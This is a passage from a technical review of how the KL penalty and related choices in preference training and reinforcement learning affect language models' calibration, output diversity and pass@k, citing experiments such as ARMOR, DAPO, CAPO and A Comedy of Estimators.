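| Reference | Ideal, β = 0.5 | Rescaled with T = 1.9 | Ideal, β = 0.05 | Rescaled with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.1% | 60.4% | 98.8% | 60.8% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 70.4% | 99.99% | 70.8% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% | 86.1% |

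At β = 0.05 the policy is far too confident, but it still ranks the questions in the right order. The reward term is roughly proportional to the reference model's log-odds, so a single temperature nearly restores calibration. This could explain why a single temperature adjustment worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues, although their reward model scored whole conversations and not just the correctness of answers.

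The calculation assumes that the policy can't learn the answers during training. If it does learn them, its higher confidence on those questions is justified.

The ranking of questions by confidence becomes less reliable when the reward also favours something unrelated to correctness. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred option a bonus on some questions because of how that option is worded. This adds the bonus divided by β to the option's log-odds. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.25 is enough to make the policy more confident on a question it would get right 60% of the time than on one it would get right 70% of the time. At β = 1, the bonus would have to exceed 0.64. With a flawed reward, a small β can therefore distort the ranking as well as inflate confidence.

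Both kinds of loss should shrink on the training prompts as β rises. On other prompts, the penalty doesn't measure overconfidence, just as it doesn't measure a lost ability to translate. To test the effect of β directly, researchers would train several policies from one SFT model, varying only β, and record each policy's final KL, its ECE before and after rescaling, and its AUROC. None of the calibration studies in this section makes this comparison. The closest result is from Soft Preference Learning, which lowered the ECE by raising the weight on entropy relative to β.

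### Restoring calibration after preference training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested how well rescaling works on four finished public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three were trained with DPO, and the paper describes the fourth, Vicuna, as trained with RLHF. They combined questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), using 3,000 for adjustment and 2,000 for testing.

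One method was temperature scaling. The other, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trained the model on the correct letters for the 3,000 questions. The table gives the ECE for the option that each model considered most likely:

| Model | As released | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
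| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error, so inflated confidence caused much of it. The rest could come from confidence becoming worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, or from overconfidence that varies between subjects, which a single temperature can't fit. Xiao and colleagues did not report the AUROC, which would have helped separate these explanations.

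The better results from fine-tuning don't show that it recovered lost information. Fine-tuning changed many weights and taught the models something about the subjects, which raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, while temperature scaling adjusted only one number. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all four options instead of only the top one, temperature scaling had lower error than fine-tuning for all four models on the main test.

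The researchers then applied both adjustments to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that they had not used for fitting. Fine-tuning gave much better calibration for Olmo 2 and Mistral, temperature scaling was better for Vicuna, and the two were almost equal for the Llama model. So a temperature fitted on one set of questions can transfer to another, but not reliably.

Restoring calibration did not undo the preference training. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned Llama model's responses to those of a fixed opponent 22.6% of the time after the adjustment, compared with 21.4% before. The other models' win rates also stayed similar. The behaviour that preference training produces therefore doesn't depend on overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, and developers can remove much of that overconfidence afterwards.

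Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the way DPO and RLHF exaggerate majority preferences. In their account, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses then does the same with the options in multiple-choice questions. This fits the theory of the ideal policy, but they did not test it by training models with different values of β.

The researchers chose the four models partly because their calibration was notably poor, and found that the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. The results therefore show how much calibration can be repaired in badly calibrated models, but not how common poor calibration is.

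A second version of the fine-tuning also trained the models on the text of the questions. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on the main test from 62% to 83%, but left its ECE at 0.090. Xiao and colleagues argue that above some level of accuracy, further gains must worsen calibration, but they can't compute that level for a real model. On ARC-Challenge, the second version was no more accurate than the first, so most of the extra accuracy did not carry over.

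### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

In RLVR, the reward checks correctness directly, so training might damage the ranking less. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, with extended reasoning turned off. They set the KL coefficient to zero, so their experiment doesn't test whether a penalty would help.

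They measured overconfidence with the positive calibration error (PCE), which is the ECE restricted to groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the text, they attribute these figures to AIME24, a set of 2024 competition problems, but the figures match the average over five mathematics benchmarks in the paper's main results. On AIME24 alone, the PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

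The other averages in those results are less one-sided:

| Average over five benchmarks | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The ordinary ECE improved. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, but accuracy rose at least as much, so the overall gap between them did not widen. The ECE also fell on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-14B and on four of the five for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In this experiment, GRPO therefore damaged calibration on one measure but not on ordinary ECE.

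The PCE figures also conflict with the printed definition, because the PCE is larger than the ECE after GRPO. By that definition, the PCE adds up only some of the terms in the ECE, and none of those terms can be negative, so it can't be larger. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers instead of all answers, which would make the two numbers hard to compare.

The measure of confidence is doubtful too. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. For a 1,000-token solution with a probability of 0.99 for every token, that product is about 0.00004. Average confidences of 0.88 and 0.98 are only plausible if the researchers used a per-token average. Such an average measures how predictable the wording is, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the chance that the final answer is right. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98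 does show that the policy became less varied from token to token.

The AUROC avoids this difficulty because it uses only the order of the confidences. It fell on four of the five mathematics benchmarks. But when Ma and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems, it rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Unpenalised GRPO therefore doesn't always damage the ranking.

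They also asked the models to state their confidence in words after each answer. The average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the trained model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The starting model's stated confidence was already a poor guide, so a KL penalty would have little to preserve.

Training the stated confidence directly worked much better. The reasoning and the confidence statement received separate rewards, and each reward affected only its own part of the response. The target confidence combined whether the answer was right with how many of the eight sampled answers to that problem were right. Again with no KL penalty, the resulting model matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy, at 60.8%, and had an ECE of 0.128, so good calibration did not require staying close to the reference.

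Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that a model trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or entropy bonus must put all its probability on one correct response, but their appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses does equally well.

### A closer look at the ranking

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking in more detail in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems, also with a KL coefficient of zero. They measured confidence by the average log-probability per token and checked only whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones, without treating the score as a probability of being right.

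The study compared the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same problem, then averaged over problems. This is a harder test than comparing answers from a whole benchmark, where a model can score well by being less confident on difficult problems. During GRPO training, accuracy on AIME problems rose steadily while this within-problem AUC steadily fell. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, it ended at 0.54, which means that the model was more confident in a right answer than a wrong one only slightly more often than not. Changing the temperature could not make that confidence a useful signal.

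Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to how GRPO treats pairs of responses. Its updates raise the model's confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones, and do so equally strongly whether or not the right answer already has the higher confidence. Suppose there are two pairs, and in each the right answer leads by 0.1. If training widens the first lead to 0.6 and lets the second fall to −0.1, the total lead, which GRPO implicitly increases, grows from 0.2 to 0.5, but the right answer now leads in only one of the two pairs.

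Their alternative, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces the lead t in each pair with the loss

ln( 1 + exp(−t/τ) )

where τ is about 0.5. The loss hardly changes once a right answer is well ahead, so training concentrates on pairs that are close or in the wrong order. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUC was 0.79 with CAPO, compared with 0.54 with GRPO. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. Accuracy was about the same as with GRPO or better.

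The better ranking was useful for choosing among several sampled answers. When the researchers used the model's confidence to make this choice, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of AIME problems after CAPO and 33.3% after GRPO.

CAPO uses a reference model to filter training answers, not to compute a KL penalty. It ignores right answers to which the reference assigns very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns very high probability, since their reasoning may be nearly sound. Without this filter, accuracy stagnated or fell. Adding the filter to ordinary GRPO did not improve the AUC. So the reference's probabilities can help training even when nothing keeps the policy close to the reference.

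A KL penalty might limit the damage to the ranking, but the penalised objective has no term specifically for it. For a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to every wrong one, which should improve the ranking on the training problems. The decline on new problems therefore more likely comes from how the updates generalise to them, which the penalty doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems and makes the policy more confident in both right and wrong answers.

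### When every sample agrees

Token probabilities are not always available, and for a long answer they mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. A common alternative is to ask the model the same question several times. The more its answers agree, the more confident it probably is. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

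This method needs a model whose answers vary when it is unsure. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. Its semantic entropy is zero on all 100, so the method can't distinguish the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones, and the method's AUROC is 0.5 by definition. If we treat agreement as confidence, the model is 100% confident and 60% accurate.

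In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens by sampling ten answers from an aligned model to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. The model gave only one kind of answer to 40% of the questions when answers were compared by pairs of adjacent words, and to 79% when they were compared by numerical representations of meaning. However, such representations can group together similar sentences that give different answers.

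Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions with a single kind of answer from 62% to 38%. Adjusting the temperature can correct the probabilities of four lettered options, but it did little to restore alternative answers in free text.

On the questions where all samples agreed, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.603, which is weak but better than chance. The policy can spread probability over several next words or phrasings even when its samples all say the same thing. In the Olmo results, too, outputs still varied in wording as they became less varied in meaning.

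Liu followed one family of models, based on Mistral-7B, through its training stages:

| Stage | Questions with only one kind of answer | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.0% | 1.175 nats |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.055 nats |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 0.776 nats |

DPO had the larger effect on both measures, but even after DPO, few questions had only one kind of answer. The share of such questions differed much more between model families. It was 28.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% for its pretrained version, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, which was trained with both DPO and RLVR. Preference training can therefore leave samples varied enough for these methods, depending on the data and settings.

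Liu concludes that KL regularisation alone is not enough to prevent the problem, citing the comparison between the two Qwen3-14B models. That comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, since the models differ in their whole post-training and Liu did not vary β. The penalty may have been too weak or irrelevant, or the SFT reference may already have lost much of its variety.

Even varied samples might not have made uncertainty estimates useful on TruthfulQA. On a set of 200 questions, including those with varied answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on the full benchmark. A model that learned one of the benchmark's misconceptions from its pretraining text can repeat it consistently even without RLHF.

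Token entropy was a clearer signal of correctness in mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.724. When Liu kept only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%.

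## What does the KL penalty preserve in reinforcement learning for reasoning?

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty because they want the policy to move far from the starting model. Others keep it, partly to prevent unstable training. With or without the penalty, a model can get better at solving problems on the first attempt while losing solutions it used to find occasionally. Experiments show that the penalty prevents this loss only under some conditions, and that common implementations don't apply the penalty the formula describes.

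### Why DAPO has no KL term

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open training system that several later studies build on. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model to solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning, and they removed the KL term. They explain this choice only briefly. RLHF, they write, aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving too far from the initial model. A model that learns to reason at length can move very far from it, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

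This is a good reason to expect a penalty to slow learning, but the model may still lose something valuable without one. The type of reward provides a better argument for dropping the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the policy where their reward model was valid. DAPO compares the final answer with a known correct one, and that check stays valid however far the policy moves.

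Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% after five changes to the algorithm. Removing the KL term was not one of the five, so these results don't show what its removal contributed.

One of the changes, called Clip-Higher, was meant to preserve variety. In early runs the policy's entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some problems became nearly identical. PPO and GRPO normally stop raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the responses were sampled. A token at 90% can therefore reach near certainty in one step, while a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28%, so a token that starts at 1% and always rises by the maximum passes 50% in 16 steps instead of 22. Entropy stayed higher after this change, which loosens the limit on each step rather than penalising the policy's total distance from the starting model.

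### Better first answers, fewer solvable problems

Researchers often measure this kind of loss with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here are 100 imaginary problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Problems | Chance per attempt, before | Chance per attempt, after |
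|---|---|---|
| 60 easy problems | 80% | 95% |
| 10 hard problems | 5% | 60% |
| 20 other hard problems | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 problems it never solves | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 49.5% | 63.0% |
| **pass@64** | 88.9% | 71.2% |

The trained model gives better results to someone who asks once, but someone who can check 64 attempts, for example with a proof checker, does better with the original.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a smaller version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems using GRPO with β = 0, and then sampled 256 answers to each test problem. These are the results on MATH-500:

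| k | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

On AIME 2025, pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Part of the gain at k = 1 may come from how the model presents its answers. Chen and colleagues loosened the grading to accept a response if any of its boxed expressions matched the right answer. This raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark, so some of its apparent errors came from where it put the answer. They interpret part of the early gain from training as better instruction following.

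Pass@k also measures only one kind of diversity. A model that always uses the same successful method has a pass@k of 100%, so the score can hold steady while the methods become less varied. If the score falls, the model is finding some solutions less often. As noted earlier, the ideal policy for a correct-or-incorrect reward can't explain such a loss, so the loss must come from how training proceeds or how its effects spread to other problems.

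### Narrowing despite a penalty

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the starting model. As training progressed, they compared all the responses a run had produced so far with an equal number from the starting model on the same training problems. The training run solved problems faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer than the starting model.

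In this run, the model also produced fewer distinct answers to problems it had not yet solved. This is surprising, because when every response in a group is wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The only direct pressure on the policy then comes from the KL penalty, which pulls it back towards the starting model. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model settles on fixed answers to the problems it can solve, the loss of diversity carries over to the others.

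The penalty was therefore too weak to undo this side effect, even on prompts it covered. It may still have slowed the loss, since the comparison was with the starting model, not an unpenalised run.

### Resuming training at the peak

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several strengths of the KL penalty at the point where training starts to do harm. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 steps and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference model and setting the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0.

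No value of β that Huang and colleagues tested gave both stability and lasting improvement. Without a KL penalty, accuracy began to fall at once. With β at 0.1 or below, the penalty only delayed the decline, though at 0.1 accuracy improved briefly first. At β = 1.0 the policy was stable but stopped improving. For comparison, they report that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001. They chose the checkpoint for its AIME 2024 score and then judged the new runs on the same benchmark, which could exaggerate the later decline.

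After 100 further steps, Huang and colleagues measured the KL in both directions. Larger values of β reduced the reverse KL drastically, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and remained far higher. The policy rarely produced text to which the reference model assigned low probability, but it gave very low probability to some text the reference would produce. They conclude that the policy had lost useful ways of reasoning and kept a few shortcuts.

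The gap between the two measures doesn't prove this by itself, because it also appears when a policy learns to give fewer wrong answers. Suppose the reference is right 40% of the time and training raises that to 99%, without changing how the policy solves the problem. The reverse KL is then 0.86 nats and the forward KL is 2.09. The conclusion is still plausible because accuracy fell at the same time. A better test would measure the forward KL on the reference's correct responses alone.

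### A small model that keeps its variety

In a much simpler setting, the penalty did preserve diversity. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. They trained it first on random example paths, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid path. They measured diversity by counting the different correct paths in 100 attempts at each pair of endpoints.

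Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually gave only one path for each. Its accuracy on new pairs rose at first, then declined as the variety of paths disappeared. With a penalty, it kept many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. Strengthening the penalty increased variety and reduced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, unpenalised training narrows the policy even among equally good choices. Suppose two next steps are both valid, and the policy takes each half the time. Each update raises the score of whichever step the policy sampled. One update might move the split to 73% and 27%, with either step equally likely to gain. The average split over many runs is still even, but each run has become less balanced. Further updates tend to push each run towards one step or the other.

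The proof covers an algorithm that reinforces every correct response, even when all the sampled responses to a problem are correct. GRPO makes no reward-based update in that case, so this drift should stop for that problem, but it can continue while some responses are still wrong.

With a penalty, the probabilities settle where each next step k that the policy still takes satisfies

π(k) ∝ ρ(k) · exp( P(k)/β )

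Here P(k) is the chance that the path is valid if the policy takes that step. This is the formula for the ideal policy, applied to one step at a time. It keeps a valid but rare step from disappearing, but also limits how common that step can become. Wang and colleagues infer that the penalty helps when the reference is already capable and holds back learning when the reference is weak. This conclusion rests on the formula, because all these runs started from the same model and so didn't compare strong and weak references. The theorem also allows a step to have zero probability, so a step the policy has already dropped can stay at zero.

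In both studies, strong penalties prevented a decline but also limited learning. The results for moderate penalties differ, perhaps partly because the references differed. The small model's reference was the model before any reinforcement learning, when it still had its full variety. In the *ARMOR* experiment, the reference had already gone through about 140 steps, so the penalty could protect only the variety that remained. A network of 100 points also offers far fewer choices at each step than reasoning in ordinary language, which makes it easier for training to sample the rare ones.

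### The penalty that the code applies

A developer can't compute the exact KL over whole responses, because there are too many possible responses. Training code estimates it from the sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. With r = ρ/π for each sampled token, they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the difference in log-probabilities that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Both equal the true KL on average.

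Training depends on the gradient of the estimate, however, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the penalty on each response and how often each response appears. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, the algorithm accounts only for the change in how often responses appear. If the code adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly, the algorithm accounts only for the change in the penalty on each response.

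A choice between two tokens shows the difference. Suppose the reference gives each token 50% and the policy has moved to 80% for the first and 20% for the second. The table shows the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first token's score. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference. The correct value for the reverse KL is 0.22. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models with each version.

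| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | stable |

With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero at any β, so the penalty only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, the sign is wrong in this example, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. K3 is largest for tokens that the policy has made much rarer than in the reference, so subtracting it from the reward discourages those tokens even more. A paper could report β = 0.1 for all four versions, although only the first applies the penalty in the usual formula.

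GRPO popularised putting the K3 estimator directly in the loss. The average gradient of this term is that of the forward KL for each token, given the text the policy has written so far. A GRPO run with a "reverse KL penalty" may therefore be closer to minimising a forward KL one token at a time.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with each stable version of the penalty. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores with K1 in the reward were higher than with the other version, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science. The researchers attribute the advantage to the correct gradient of K1 in the reward. But the same β doesn't produce equally strong penalties in the two versions, and smaller β generally gave better results in both, so K1 in the reward may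 have done better partly because it restrained the policy less.

Higher values of β also lowered scores on the science questions, which were outside the training data. This is further evidence that a stronger penalty doesn't always protect performance on other tasks.

The penalty was more useful when training used responses from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Large training runs often do this to avoid waiting for each update to finish. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on Countdown, training became unstable without a penalty. A β of only 0.005 helped stabilise it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. This is a practical reason to keep a small penalty even if it does little for diversity.

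These results complicate the explanation in *ARMOR*, where Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the reverse KL because it does little to discourage a policy from dropping solutions. But their main experiments put K3 in the loss, where K3's gradient is that of a forward KL for each token. They found the same pattern with a third estimate, half the squared difference in log-probabilities, whose gradient matches the reverse KL, so the direction of the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

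Sampling may be another part of the explanation. Suppose the reference starts a solution with a certain method 50% of the time, and the policy now does so 0.1% of the time. A group of eight responses has only a 0.8% chance of including the method. When the method does appear, K3 in the loss gives it a weight of 0.5/0.001, or 500. So the gradient can be correct on average even though almost every update lacks the method's contribution. A forward-KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses therefore does little to protect a method that the policy has almost stopped sampling.

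### Moving the reference

Huang and colleagues also tried penalising distance from the pretrained model instead of the best checkpoint, and accuracy fell rapidly. A pretrained model that solves few problems is a poor reference, so some developers replace the reference during training with a recent version of the policy. The penalty then protects what the policy has just learned while letting it keep changing.

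However, resetting the reference weakens the protection of the original model. If the policy drops half of the reference's probability mass between resets, the KL from the current reference never exceeds 0.69 nats. After three rounds, the policy keeps only an eighth of the original mass and is 2.08 nats from the original model, but the penalty no longer measures that distance. As noted earlier, repeated resets have the same target as steadily lowering β.

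Some evidence suggests that resetting the reference model improves performance. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. In Huang and colleagues' method, which uses the reference to generate examples, resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never resetting it. These results show that a fixed reference can limit a policy's performance, but they don't show that resetting preserves the original model's capabilities.

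### Training on the reference's own solutions

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, also called ARMOR, replaces the KL penalty with samples from the reference model. For each problem, the policy generates all but one of the responses in the group, and the last is a correct response from the reference model. Training raises the probability of that response along with the policy's own correct responses, so a solution method that the policy has nearly stopped using can still appear. If the reference model uses a solution method 10% of the time and the policy uses it 0.1% of the time, eight samples from the reference model have a 57% chance of including it, compared with 0.8% for eight samples from the policy.

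A second change uses a mixture of the policy and the reference to adjust the limit on each update, allowing larger steps on tokens that are likely under the reference. Used alone, this change raised peak accuracy but did not prevent the later decline. Adding the reference's solutions prevented the decline.

Combining both changes raised accuracy above the earlier peak in all three main experiments. The table averages results from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC mathematics competitions. QAE is an alternative reinforcement-learning algorithm.

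| Model and original training | Accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% → 45.8% | 60.5% → 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% → 44.8% | 56.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% → 54.3% | 70.6% → 72.2% |

The 200 to 240 extra steps therefore improved first answers without lowering the average pass@16. Scores on general science and knowledge questions rose by 2 to 6 points in the two DAPO experiments but fell by 1 to 2 points with QAE. The comparison starts from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the method recovered anything the first stage of training had removed.

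Like the replay of pretraining text in InstructGPT, this approach can protect only what its examples contain. Huang and colleagues skip problems for which the reference model produces no correct answer, and they add only one reference solution per group.

### Matching a distribution

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that a KL penalty may keep a policy near its reference, but doesn't stop it from settling on one of several high-reward answers. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to the usual GRPO objective to spread probability over good responses. The term gives each response in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the response's reward and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. It penalises the squared difference between that target and the policy's relative preference for each response. If all eight responses in a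 group are correct, the target gives each an equal share.

DMPO was tested on problems such as finding a short route between many cities, where a valid answer is easy to find but a good one is not. A policy that keeps repeating its first valid answer will rarely find the best one. On text problems, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a specialised solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. On problems with images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%.

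Li and colleagues describe DMPO as an approximation to minimising a forward KL, but its target covers much less than the full forward KL would, because it includes only responses that the policy has just sampled. DMPO therefore can't bring back a solution method that no longer appears in those samples. It also compares responses by their average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't count as unlikely merely because they are long. If one solution has 100 tokens and another has 200, both with an average log-probability of −0.1, DMPO treats them as equally likely, although the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write the shorter one.

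Song and colleagues instead change the reward. One of their methods keeps the KL penalty and subtracts a small amount from the reward when an answer repeats others in the same group. On unsolved problems, groups of eight responses contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 under ordinary GRPO. On solved problems, both methods averaged about 2.3. At the end of training, the new method also had a better pass@k at large k. It works where there are few enough possible final answers to count, so it would not transfer easily to essays or to proofs that all reach the same conclusion.

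DMPO and the penalty on repetition spread probability over what the policy already samples, which can stop it from narrowing further, whereas ARMOR can also bring back a solution that the policy rarely writes. Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean results are compatible with this distinction. They trained a policy toward a filtered version of the reference, and it solved more problems with divergences closer to the forward KL.

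### Diversity collapse as overtraining

Chen and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to updates that no longer help. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256, and it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the policy already prefers.

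Their own training run fit the pattern this account predicts. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had never solved in 256 attempts, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so a lower pass@256 can hide newly solvable problems.

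Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes generally lowered it. The result supports their account, but part of the benefit may come from penalising failures, and not just from choosing unsolved problems. When every response is wrong, this version of training can only lower the probability of the sampled mistakes, which moves probability to other responses.

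Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much further training could still help. With their settings, the weight is 6.0 when none of the eight responses is correct, 2.1 when one is, 0.7 when two are and 0.2 when three are. Training skips problems with four or more correct responses. They combined this with a smaller reward for correct answers, and pass@256 then equalled or exceeded the starting model's on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, pass@256 was 96.6%, compared with 93.0% after GRPO, but pass@1 was slightly lower (75.6% against 77.5%).

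Stopping early gave some of the same benefit. Chen and colleagues compared 5 passes through the data with 20, using another method that reduces the reward for correct answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, the shorter run had a pass@256 of 77.4% and the longer one 73.7%, but the shorter run's pass@1 was about two points lower.

All of these runs set the KL coefficient to zero, so they show that developers can avoid much of the loss without a penalty, but not whether a penalty would have prevented it. Under GRPO, when all eight responses to a problem are correct, the reward produces no update. Only a penalty would then directly update the policy on that problem, pulling it back towards the reference model's mix of solutions. That could counteract overtraining on the problems where Chen and colleagues find it most harmful. But in the experiments by Song and colleagues,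 the penalty was also the only direct source of updates on unsolved problems, and the policy's answers still became less varied.

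## Are the lost properties gone from the model, or only absent from its default answers?

Researchers found most of the losses described so far by giving a model a plain prompt, sampling some responses and counting what was missing. Such a test can't show whether the missing knowledge or variety is gone from the weights or only absent from the model's default answers. A model that tells the same joke every time may have lost all its other jokes, or it may produce them when asked for a list. The view that the KL penalty mainly protects fluency is stronger if the missing knowledge and variety are gone than if a different prompt brings them back.

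The lost properties may well reappear on prompts that training never used. The KL penalty isn't computed on those prompts, but neither is the reward, so training affects the model's answers to them only indirectly. For example, if the training prompts ask only for single jokes, any change in the model's lists of jokes is a side effect, and only experiments can show how far such side effects extend.

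### Where pretrained and post-trained models differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the changes one token at a time. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same query and preceding text, and checked where it ranked the post-trained model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

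When Llama-2-7B was compared with its chat version, the chat model's token was also the pretrained model's most probable token at 77.7% of positions, and was among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one answer, the tokens that gave the dog breed the user had asked for, and its weight and length, were also the pretrained model's most probable tokens.

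Post-training changed the models' style but largely kept their content, which is almost the reverse of what the fluency view predicts. If training under a penalty kept the text natural and little else, post-trained models should sound much like the pretrained ones but assert different things. Both styles are fluent, so the result is compatible with the penalty protecting fluency, but it counts against the claim that little else survives.

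The KL penalty can't fully explain this, however. Llama-2-chat went through RLHF, but Lin and colleagues also compared two models that they describe as trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, yet only 5% to 7% of tokens shifted in all three comparisons, and the shifted tokens were often the same words. The comparison gives no β for Llama-2-chat, so it shows what post-training changed but not what the penalty prevented.

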